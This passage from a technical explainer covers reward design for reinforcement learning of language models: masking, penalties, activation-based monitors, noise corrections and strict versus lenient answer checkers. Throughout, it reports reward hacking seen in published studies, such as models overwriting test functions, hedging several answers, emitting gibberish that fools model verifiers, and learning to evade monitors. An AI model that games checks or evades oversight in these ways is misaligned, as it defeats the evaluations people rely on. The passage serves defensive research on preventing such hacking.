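- A timeout can mean an endless loop, a correct but slow program, or an overloaded test machine.
- A judging model can be almost undecided between "correct" and "wrong".
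- A monitor, which is an extra check that looks for cheating, can flag a pass as a likely exploit.

A final answer can also be ambiguous, which the next section covers.

Truncation, flaky tests and timeouts mostly affect honest work, so the main risk is penalizing a good response. Reinforcing an exploit is the greater risk when a monitor flags a response that would otherwise earn full reward.

### Four treatments of one group

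Suppose a group of eight responses has three clear passes, three clear failures and two doubtful responses. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0. With masking, the trainer computes the average and standard deviation of the rewards from only the six clear responses. In the last row, doubtful responses earn −1.

| Treatment of the doubtful responses | 3 clear passes | 3 clear failures | 2 doubtful responses |
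|---|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| Count as failures | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Mask | +1.00 | −1.00 | no update |
| Score below failure | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |

Masking treats a doubtful response better than a clear failure. A model that can't solve the problem would therefore avoid a penalty by making its failure doubtful, such as by writing until it reaches the length limit.

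The penalty in the last row also lowers the group's average, so the clear failures end up only slightly below it. If the doubtful responses scored −3, the average would be −0.375 and the clear failures would get a positive advantage of +0.24. In a group with no passes, any penalty gives the clear failures a positive advantage. This is useful if the doubtful responses are exploits, because it moves the model back toward honest attempts, but it also reinforces wrong answers.

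A judge that reports its own uncertainty allows a graded penalty:

reward = *m* − λ*u*

Here *m* is the judge's score, *u* is the uncertainty of that score, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Bayesian reward models such as Yang and colleagues' produce both *m* and *u*. With λ = 1, a score of 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.1 becomes 0.8, and a score of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.3 becomes 0.3. The penalty barely lowers the reward for an exploit that gets a high score with very low uncertainty.

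### Responses that hit the length limit

Truncation is the most common source of doubt. Gupta and Joshi report that penalizing truncated responses acts like random noise in the reward, and that masking them helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long. A likely reason is that a short limit cuts off many sound solutions, while a response with no answer after a very long attempt is probably stuck, so it is fair to count it as a failure.

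Some trainers mask truncated responses only partly. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, left responses that reached 8,192 tokens out of the update but kept them in the group's average. In the group of eight, this would give the clear passes and failures the advantages in the table's second row.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, can instead penalize responses increasingly as they approach the length limit. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested DAPO with a penalty that began 2,048 tokens before the limit and rose to 1, so a response that finished halfway through this range lost 0.5. The penalty encourages the model to finish in time, but a correct solution that needs the extra tokens receives a lower reward than a short one.

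### How large a penalty must be

Suppose a monitor flags exploits with probability *d*. A missed exploit earns 1 and a flagged one scores −*c*, so *c* measures how far it falls below an ordinary failure. Honest attempts pass with probability *s* and so earn *s* on average. Exploiting stops paying when

(1 − *d*) − *dc* < *s*

which rearranges to

*c* > (1 − *d* − *s*) / *d*

If the monitor catches one exploit in five (*d* = 0.2), the penalty must exceed 3.5 on problems the model solves 10% of the time and 1 on problems it solves 60% of the time. If the monitor catches more than 90% of exploits, counting flagged responses as failures (*c* = 0) is enough even on the harder problems.

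Masking cannot meet this condition unless the monitor catches every exploit. Any exploit it misses still reaches the update and receives a reward of 1. While the exploit is rare, masking 90% of its uses makes it spread roughly a tenth as fast. Even with a perfect monitor, masking only stops the exploit from being rewarded and does not train the model to use it less.

Penalties become harder to set when the monitor also flags honest work. If it examines only responses that passed and wrongly flags a share *w* of honest passes, the condition becomes

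*c* > (1 − *d* − (1 − *w*)*s*) / (*d* − *ws*)

If it examines every response and penalizes a share *w* of all honest attempts, including failed ones, the denominator is *d* − *w*. The table gives the minimum penalty for *d* = 0.2.

| Honest success rate | No false alarms | 10% of honest passes flagged | 10% of all honest attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

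Checking only the responses that pass is clearly better than checking every response, because a failed response gets no reward and needs no deterrent. If the monitor checks every response and flags honest attempts as often as exploits, no penalty can remove an exploit's advantage in expected reward over an honest attempt.

False alarms can also make giving up more rewarding for the model than either an honest attempt or an exploit. With a penalty of 7.1 and a success rate of 10%, honest attempts and exploits both average −0.62, while a response that fails without arousing suspicion earns 0. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a run as reward hacking if exploits outnumber correct responses, or if the share of correct responses falls below half the starting model's rate. The second criterion allows for a collapse into giving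 up, which the paper regards as a way of hacking the monitor.

The detection rate *d* also changes during training, because the model may have several exploits available and the monitor catches some more often than others. A penalty of 4 deters an exploit with a detection rate of 20%, but a variant that the monitor catches only 5% of the time still earns an average reward of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Deterring that variant would take a penalty above 17 on the harder problems. Models can learn to evade a monitor during training, so a detection rate measured beforehand may be too high.

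### Penalties and screening compared

The clearest direct comparison comes from *Steering RL Training* (ariaw, Engels and Nanda, 2025), which benchmarks ways to prevent reward hacking. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. In the prompt, they named the function that would test the solution, `run_tests()`, but did not mention that the model could overwrite it by defining its own version.

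Before training, Qwen exploited or tried to exploit this loophole in 0.09% of responses. Without intervention, it learned to exploit the loophole in every run, within about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. After these runs, 79% of responses passed only the model's own tests. Another 14% solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function.

The researchers tried two ways of handling responses that a monitor flagged. The penalty subtracted the full reward for a correct solution, so a flagged exploit earned the same reward as an ordinary failure. Screening, their name for masking, left flagged responses out of the update. They ran each combination of monitor and treatment three times.

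With a ground-truth monitor, penalizing and screening both worked, and the models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. The penalty kept exploitation near 0%, while screening let it rise to 0.9%. Screening removed every exploit from training but kept correct solutions that also replaced the test function, and these became more common. The researchers think this related behavior indirectly encouraged exploits.

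They then made the monitor less accurate by flipping some of its verdicts at random. At both 90% and 70% accuracy, the penalty reduced exploitation more than screening did but also hurt coding performance more. GRPO applies a penalty to the whole response, so a false alarm discourages every part of an honest solution.

The deterrence calculation suggests that the penalty was too small for these weaker monitors. With a 90% accurate monitor, an exploit averages 0.1 and an honest attempt averages *s* − 0.1, because one honest attempt in ten loses 1. Exploiting therefore earns more reward on average than honest attempts until the model solves more than 20% of the problems. With a 70% accurate monitor, the threshold is 60%. But only one penalty run in the benchmark ended with exploitation above 20%, and its monitor was 90% accurate. The exploit was so rare at the start that slowing it may have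 been enough to keep it from spreading in 200 steps, and a longer run could have ended differently.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a monitor prevents exploitation. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. The researchers trained one on examples of exploits and honest solutions. It was only about 80% accurate during training, but the penalty based on it reduced exploitation to 0%, while the 90% accurate monitor with random errors allowed an average of 15%. The researchers suspect that the probe also detected early signs of an exploit.

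The other monitor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged whether each response was cheating. Its accuracy fell to about 50% during training, but it still caught 85% to 95% of exploits. It gave some protection when used for penalties but failed in two of three runs when used for screening. Most of its errors were evidently false alarms, and coding performance suffered under both treatments. How well a monitor deters exploits depends on the share it catches, and its false alarms reduce how much the model being trained learns.

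Screening can also fail when the monitor flags too many responses. In one run with the probe, screening eventually removed more than half of the responses. The few exploits the probe missed then made up a larger share of the remaining responses, and the model learned to exploit the loophole.

### Penalties based on a model's activations

Two studies from 2026 used models' activations to penalize or discount rewards. Wu and Tang, whose models rewrote the tests for LeetCode problems, looked for a pattern in the activations associated with taking shortcuts. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. Each pair contrasted a shortcut, such as closing a support ticket without fixing the problem, with doing the work properly. They averaged the difference in activations between the two sentences across 60 pairs to get a shortcut direction, which correctly sorted the 20 pairs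 they had set aside.

During training, each response gets a shortcut score for how far its activations point in this direction. The trainer converts the score into *z*, the number of standard deviations above the group's average, and changes the reward only when *z* is positive. Wu and Tang tested two formulas:

- additive: *r*′ = *r* − α*z*
- multiplicative: *r*′ = *r*(1 − ασ(*z*))

Here α sets the strength of the penalty and σ is a sigmoid that rises from 0.5 at *z* = 0 toward 1. It matters that the penalty is one-sided, because a bonus for low scores would reward the model for suppressing the activity itself.

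The table shows the results with α = 2, along with a penalty based on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. All figures are percentages. The researchers measured solved problems without access to the tests.

| Method | Phi-4-mini rewrites tests | Phi-4-mini solves | Llama-3.2-3B rewrites tests | Llama-3.2-3B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
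| Additive discount | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Multiplicative discount | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |

The strength of the discount made a large difference. When Wu and Tang used the multiplicative formula with α = 1, Phi-4-mini still rewrote the tests 84.0% of the time. The deterrence condition may explain this. An exploit with *z* = 1 normally earns 3.5. The multiplicative formula reduces that to 0.94 with α = 1, which is still better than failing, and to −1.62 with α = 2. The additive formula with α = 2 reduces it only to 1.5.

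Even the best version left many exploits, perhaps because *z* compares responses only with their own group. If nearly every response in a group is an exploit, roughly half of them have below-average shortcut scores and keep their full reward. The same comparison can also reduce the reward for legitimate responses in a group without exploits. This seems to have hurt performance little, since Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems when trained with the discount but without the loophole, compared with 15.2% with neither. The multiplicative formula also reduced test rewriting from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B.

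Ustaomeroglu and Qu built their monitor before GPT-OSS-20B had learned to cheat. Another language model wrote examples of cheating and honest reasoning about programming problems. They fed these examples to GPT-OSS-20B and trained a small network to recognize cheating from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B in an environment with three known loopholes. The instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them.

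The monitor scores every token from 0 to 1. Besides a small reward for correct formatting, a token earns

- −4 if its own score is above 0.5;
- +4 if its score is 0.5 or lower, the response passes the tests, and fewer than 20 of its tokens score above 0.7;
- 0 otherwise.

A heavily flagged response loses the reward for passing, and the extra penalty falls on the tokens where the model plans or writes the exploit. Training is therefore less likely to punish harmless parts of the response.

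The researchers trained for 720 steps, twice as long as the original run that had produced frequent cheating. In all three repetitions, detected cheating stayed near zero, and the model passed the tests honestly more often than one trained without the monitor. A simple linear probe used in the same way worked about as well. These results are stronger than those from 200 steps because the runs were longer, but they cover only one model and exploits the researchers knew in advance, and the check for cheating looked mainly for those exploits.

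A third monitor measured activations along the average difference between cheating and honest text, much like Wu and Tang's shortcut direction. It failed because it also flagged ordinary text. The reward fell to zero, and the researchers stopped the run at step 90. When a monitor also flags honest solutions, the model has no reliable way to earn reward, and a larger penalty makes this worse.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried adding the monitor's score directly to the training loss. Training could then lower the score by changing the activations the monitor reads without changing the model's behavior. With their main monitor, cheating stayed low for about 300 steps but eventually returned in all three runs. By step 720, none of the monitors used this way flagged known cheating responses when the researchers ran them through the trained models. With the reward-based penalty, their main monitor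 still caught nearly all of these responses.

### Correcting for known error rates

A designer may also know how often a verifier errs without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two corrections for this situation. The backward correction replaces the reward *r*, which is 0 or 1, with

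*r̂* = (*r* − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates, and the denominator is Youden's index *J*. If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, the reward becomes 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14 for a pass and −0.2/0.7 ≈ −0.29 for a rejection. Correct responses then average 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 ≈ 1, and wrong ones average 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 ≈ 0. The errors cancel on average, although a single response can still get the wrong reward.

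The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It weights a pass by FNR and a rejection by FNR − 1, so that the average update points in the direction a perfect verifier would give. These weights average 0 for correct responses and −*J* for wrong ones, whatever the false-positive rate. To estimate the FNR during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rule-based verifier rejected.

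The backward correction only shifts and rescales the reward, so GRPO's standardization would cancel it. Cai and colleagues apply both of their corrections after group normalization, as Gupta and Joshi explain. Wu and Tang can apply their penalty on flagged responses before standardization, which doesn't cancel it because the penalty can give two passing responses different rewards. Cai and colleagues' forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected correct answers because of their format. With ordinary verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

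El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use the same backward formula but divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. To find the error rates, they set aside a fifth of the training problems, altered half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted the verifier's mistakes.

El Mansouri and colleagues mostly tested the correction with Dr. GRPO, which has no divisor. With AceMath-7B-RM as the verifier, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.52% to 59.21%. But subtracting the group's average removes the constant in the formula, so when all prompts share one pair of error rates, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/*J*, here about 1.7. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty and can speed up learning, but it doesn't change which responses training favors. In one test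 with simulated errors, the model trained with the correction reached 71.04%, compared with 65.69% for training with a perfect verifier. They suggest that the correction helps the model generalize, but the larger updates may also have contributed.

The results with ordinary GRPO are less certain. Correcting the reward but keeping the usual divisor should have no effect, yet it changed accuracy by −3.65 and +0.76 points in the two comparisons. Differences between runs may therefore be as large as the full method's gains of 2.65 and 2.81 points.

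Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on a harder kind of error. They used wrong answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the reference answers for mathematics problems, then trained the same model on them. Before training, they removed the 16.4% of the data that failed a recheck, because many of those answers were actually right. When half of the problems had wrong references, the correction did not consistently beat plain GRPO, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. The correction and the four other methods they tried were all 3.1 to 7.3 points less accurate than GRPO with correct references.

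The correction assumes that errors are random, but a wrong reference answer causes the same error every time. Suppose half of the prompts have correct references and perfect verdicts. On the other half, the verifier rejects every correct response and accepts 40% of the wrong ones, because they match the reference. The average false-negative rate is 50% and the average false-positive rate is 20%, so *J* is 0.3 overall, but it is −0.4 on the prompts with wrong references. A backward correction based on the averages would give the wrong reference answer a reward of 2.67 and the correct answer −0.67. The forward correction also applies one error rate to every prompt, so it can't reverse the preference for the wrong answer on these prompts either.

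Wrong answers that the model already tends to give are especially easy to reinforce. When all the references were wrong, Qwen earned 149% more reward during training than with correct references, because matching its own mistakes was easier than solving the problems. It also explored less, and its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower.

If an exploit works on every prompt, the corrections give it the same reward as an honest solution that passes, so at best they restore the speed of learning without removing the incentive to exploit. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

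For wrong reference answers, repairing the data worked much better than the forward correction. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples that ask a model to turn a question into a database query and found errors in 62% of them. Across five models, training on the repaired examples instead of the originals raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. Models trained on the originals with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the repaired examples.

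## Strict and lenient reading of answers

Doubtful verdicts commonly arise in answer checking, when a response contains two possible final answers or writes its answer differently from the reference. A strict checker rejects such responses, while a lenient one accepts them if they are correct under some reading.

Strict rules about where the answer goes and how many answers a response may give can remove an exploit completely with little downside. Being strict about how the answer is written does more harm, because the model often has no information about which form the reference uses.

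### From response to verdict

A checker extracts the final answer from the response, normalizes it by removing differences that don't matter (such as extra spaces) and compares it with the reference. The example program in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for the last answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a box around a result. If it finds no box, it takes the text after "final answer:" or, failing that, after "answer:". It then strips the spaces from both ends and gives a reward of 1 only if the remaining text is identical to the reference.

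If the reference is `1/2`, this program accepts `\boxed{1/2}` and rejects `\boxed{0.5}`. It also finds no answer in `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, because its search pattern doesn't allow braces inside the box.

Widely used checkers do more, but they still differ greatly. The table shows the results of Xin's audit of four configurations on rewritten reference answers. Math-Verify is an open-source checker from Hugging Face. The cascade tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra.

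| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Verdict returned | Largest cause of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math text normalizer | 95.2% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Three-level cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX mode | 79.9% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression mode | 53.8% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

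The two modes of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. The cascade accepted every rewrite it processed and failed on the rest without returning a verdict. A trainer that scores a missing verdict as 0 treats those failures as rejections.

Much of this strictness has no benefit, because ignoring a stray space or a final period can't help a model pass with a wrong answer. If Math-Verify's LaTeX mode handled spaces and punctuation correctly, it would accept about 98.6% of the rewrites instead of 79.9%. The gain in training would differ from this, since models don't produce all these variants equally often.

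Loosening the numerical comparison is riskier. The cascade accepted 16.0% of the answers that were off by one. It accepted all of them when the reference was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller.

### Where ambiguity enters

Other differences depend on the question:

| What the checker must decide | Example | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer counts | Two different boxed answers | The model may have corrected itself or may be guessing |
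| Whether there is a final answer | The right number appears in a sentence, with no box | It may be an intermediate result |
| Whether two forms are equal | 1/2 and 0.5 | The question may have asked for a fraction |
| Whether units match | 3 hours and 180 minutes | The checker must convert them |
| Whether rounding is acceptable | 3.14 and π | The required precision depends on the question |
| Whether the exact text matters | 43 and 43.0 | They are equal as numbers but differ as text copied from an image |

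*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two models that reason about images, describes separate checking rules for each subject. The mathematics checker compares numbers within a tolerance, while the checker for reading text in images counts how many characters the model got wrong. A language model judges physics answers that include units.

The extraction step alone can change a model's measured score on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points, according to Gupta and Joshi.

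### The case for strictness

If a checker rejects every ambiguous answer, the model gains nothing from ambiguity. The checker may also reject good work, but the model can learn to write its answers in the required way.

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. Their precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 99% after rounding on all four mathematics datasets. Their average recall, the share of correct answers they accept, was 86% to 93%.

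Language models used as verifiers tend to accept wrong answers, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Youden's index was therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

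Loose extraction can also make rules easy to exploit. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built a faulty arithmetic checker that took the first number in a response as the answer. It accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison cut it to zero.

Ray then ran a simple search that kept and varied whichever response templates earned the most reward. With the faulty checker, the average reward reached 0.967, but only 15.4% of the responses passed the strict checker. When the strict checker supplied the reward, the average reward was 0.762 and 76.2% of the responses passed. The exploits were easy to find by trial and error, but the search chose among prepared templates and trained no language model, so it doesn't show how often a real policy would find them.

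Real checkers can be lenient in a similar way. In Ray's tests, Math-Verify accepted all ten responses that mentioned the correct value in a sentence but never marked it as the final answer. A stricter checker rejected these ten and still accepted all 40 correct responses in the test. Accepting the ten was an error only if the designer requires a marked answer.

There is also evidence that models learn the format. Egashira and colleagues' models even changed language to satisfy a checker, and Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with Math-Verify learned to add `\boxed{}`. Gupta and Joshi also tested xVerify, a language model trained to compare answers. It was far more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed set of responses, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points, probably because the model trained with Math-Verify had learned to write answers that Math-Verify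 could parse.

The GLM developers first used a language model to find the final answer in each response. This worked for simple questions but became unreliable as the questions grew more varied, especially when a response was very long or repeated itself. They therefore switched to strict extraction, requiring the model being trained to mark its answer with special tokens and allowing only one marked answer.

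They also found that a weak checker in one subject could hurt the model's performance in others. During joint training on many kinds of visual tasks, the model learned shortcuts that fooled the checker for multi-image questions. After step 150, its results on science and mathematics benchmarks fell sharply, even though those subjects had a carefully tuned checker.

### The case for leniency

The main argument against strictness is that it rejects many correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined about 226,000 responses that a popular rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these responses were correct. The researchers read 200 of that group by hand and disagreed with the models on only one.

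Every response in this audit already had a boxed answer, so teaching the model to use the box would not have helped. The most common problem was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

A model can't always learn to avoid such errors. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reference answer for an angle was π/4 and the model answered 45°. If some references use degrees and others radians, and the question doesn't specify which, the model has to guess the unit as well as solve the problem. A requirement to box the answer is much easier to learn because it is the same for every problem.

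Rejecting correct answers also does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a checker rejects half of all correct answers at random. On a problem the model solves 80% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 98% chance of containing at least one accepted answer. On a problem it solves 10% of the time, the false rejections lower that chance from 57% to 34%. In the remaining groups every reward is zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

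Xu and colleagues measured this loss while training Qwen2.5-7B. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked no response correct for about 50% of the prompts, compared with 35% for the language models. So about three in ten of the prompts with no accepted response had produced a correct answer. The errors continued during training, and by the end Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected at least one correct response for 46.7% of the prompts.

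If another response in the group passes, mistakenly rejecting a correct response penalizes it rather than merely failing to reinforce it. Suppose three of eight responses are correct and the checker rejects one because of its notation. The two accepted responses get advantages of +1.73, and the rejected one gets −0.58, the same as the five wrong answers. The update then discourages the rejected response's correct reasoning along with its notation.

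Mistaken rejections may also become more common as models improve, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers. The three rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested had these recall rates:

| Dataset | Verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
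| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Developers can avoid the problem by training only on questions with simple answers, but that narrows what the model learns. Xu and colleagues used Prime Verifier to train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on 5,000 questions with easily checked answers and the other on 5,000 questions that had produced mistaken rejections. On a test of questions with hard-to-check answers, the first copy scored 53.0% and the second 58.6%. The two training sets also differed in other ways, so the form of the answers may not explain the whole gap.

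### A second look at rejected answers

In a rule-then-model cascade, a language model rechecks only the answers that the rules rejected. This is meant to combine the precision of rules with the flexibility of a model.

Xu and colleagues' TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for this purpose. It takes the question, the reference answer and the rejected answer, and outputs "True" or "False". Training with it took only about 6% more compute. The table gives percentage accuracy after training.

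| Model and test | Rules only | Rules and TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard-to-check answers | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of three standard tests | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hard-to-check answers | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of three standard tests | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Gains averaged 2.6 and 2.8 points across the four tests, but most of the improvement came from the test with hard-to-check answers. A language model graded that test, while Prime Verifier graded the other three and may have missed some correct answers. The training problems were also ones on which Prime Verifier was known to make mistakes, so a second check would probably help less on ordinary data. Gupta and Joshi note that the study doesn't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

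This omission matters because the rules in a cascade don't protect against exploits of the model verifier. If the policy answers with a single "{", the rules reject it and pass it to the verifier. If the verifier accepts it, the policy earns full reward.

Huang and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with Math-Verify alone and with several cascades. One cascade used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general reasoning model, as the second verifier. Another used a copy of that model that they had fine-tuned to judge answers. On responses that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

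The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate but much easier to exploit in training. After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. The next table compares this verifier with the best cascade the researchers reported for each dataset.

| Training data | Test | Rules only | Best cascade | Cascade with the exploited verifier |
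|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Six mathematics tests | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Six mathematics tests | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The mathematics results come from the best saved version of each model, so they understate the damage from the exploit. On the science test, the model trained with the exploited verifier ended slightly below its starting score of 36.4.

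The best cascade on DeepScaleR used the general model without fine-tuning and took 25.7% more training time than rules alone. The policy didn't exploit this verifier, but it accepted empty symbols as correct answers 23.6% of the time when the researchers attacked it directly. They suspect the policy was too weak to find this flaw. A stronger policy or a longer run might have found it.

A verifier that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning may be safer. The larger version of xVerify that Huang and colleagues tested works this way, and none of the main types of attack succeeded against it more than 1.1% of the time. They then used it in a cascade for about 550 training steps. The rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest reached 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the cascade with the general model. This result is encouraging, but it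 comes from one run, and any answer that xVerify wrongly accepts still earns full reward.

### Rewards for following the format

If a model rarely uses the required format at first, a strict checker rejects nearly everything it writes. The GLM developers dealt with this by fine-tuning on correctly formatted examples before reinforcement learning. Another common approach is to reward the format separately. Ackermann and colleagues write this kind of reward as a sum:

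reward = correctness + format

The example program in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds 0.3 to the reward if it can find an answer and 0.2 if the response contains "Step" or "Therefore". A correct response earns at least 1.3 and a wrong one at most 0.5, so a wrong response always scores lower than a correct one, whatever its format.

When a model can't solve a problem, its responses differ in reward only because of their format. Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong and contain a boxed answer, but only one contains "Therefore". That response earns 0.5 and the others earn 0.3. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its advantage is +2.65, the same as if it had been the only correct answer in the group. Ackermann and colleagues report that gradient regularization reduced excessive focus on format, among other problems.

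Giving the correctness reward only to answers in the required format avoids this, because a well-formatted wrong answer receives no more than any other wrong answer. The separate format reward is then most useful early in training, and the trainer can remove it once the model has learned the format.

*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* uses penalties to enforce a format for medical multiple-choice questions. The model must reason in one marked section and answer in another. The reward is

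*R* = *w<sub>b</sub>B* − *w<sub>a</sub>P*<sub>answer</sub> − *w<sub>s</sub>P*<sub>structure</sub>

*B* is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The three *w*s are adjustable weights. *P*<sub>structure</sub> is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

*P*<sub>answer</sub> penalizes a model that states its answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning. A small language model converts the reasoning and a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is" into vectors, then measures their similarity. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, that similarity becomes the penalty.

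Suppose the weights are 1 and an unreasoned answer has a similarity of 0.8. If correct, it earns 0.2. Reasoned responses without a penalty earn more on average if they are right more than 20% of the time, and random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. The penalty therefore removes the incentive to skip the reasoning section, provided it reliably detects responses that do.

The method produced better-formatted reasoning and less reward hacking than the baselines, with good accuracy. However, the similarity check measures wording, not the quality of the reasoning, so a model might avoid the penalty by adding medical-sounding filler that makes the section less similar to a short phrase.

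### Listing several answers

Hedging is an exploit that depends on how the checker reads answers. A model that is unsure between two answers can write both and get the reward if the checker picks out the correct one.

Suppose the model gives answer A a 50% chance of being correct and answer B a 30% chance. The table shows the expected reward under five rules.

| Rule | A only | A, then B | B, then A |
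|---|---|---|---|
| Read the first answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Read the last answer | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Accept if any answer matches | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accept any match, but divide the reward by the number of answers | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reject if there are several answers | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

If two candidate answers have probabilities *a* and *b* of being correct, listing both under the any-match rule raises the expected reward from *a* to *a* + *b*. Each further candidate adds its own probability, so the rule rewards longer lists. The gain is largest on hard problems. For a model with ten candidates at 8% each, the expected reward would be 0.08 for listing one and 0.80 for listing all ten. In a contest where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the model could guarantee full reward by listing all 1,000.

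Reading only the first or last answer removes the gain from hedging, but a hedge with the better candidate in the position that is read still earns as much as a single answer. Dividing the reward makes hedging worse than giving a single answer, unless the candidates are equally likely, when the two earn the same. Rejecting multiple answers removes the incentive to hedge, because a hedge always earns 0 while a single answer earns *a*, which is above 0 whenever the model has any chance of being right.

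This rule also rejects honest responses that box an intermediate result or correct an earlier answer. Models can learn to box only once, since the requirement is the same for every problem. A more lenient version rejects a response only if its boxed answers differ, so a model can repeat its answer without losing the reward. The checker must then determine whether two forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 are equal.

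There is little direct evidence that models learn to list conflicting answers during training. Ray lists ignoring contradictory final answers as a common checker bug, but in Ray's tests, a check for contradictions caught nothing that requiring an answer marker had missed. Rahman and colleagues' model exploited its verifier by adding a second, already solved problem, and part of their fix was to reject responses with more than one final answer.

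*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* reports the closest example. After more than 500 training steps in a pilot experiment, the model answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some language-model judges accepted these replies. Allowing only one boxed answer would not prevent the first reply, because it covers eleven whole numbers in a single answer.

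The comparison step must therefore also reject hedges inside the box. If the correct answer is 2, the checker should reject "2 or 3". If a problem has two solutions, the checker should require exactly those two and reject a longer list that includes them. A cascade can undo this protection, because the language model may accept an answer that the rules rejected, such as "a correct number between 0 and 10".

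## What cannot be learned from the verifier alone

A checker can reject "2 or 3" because its designer knows that a hedge is not an answer, and that knowledge comes from outside the training run. If a checker accepts both hedges and correct answers, no calculation on its verdicts can tell them apart. This limit applies to every way of reshaping a single verdict. Methods that use only the verifier can still work when their assumptions about exploits happen to be true, but a guarantee requires another source of information about which accepted responses are correct.

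### The robot in the shower

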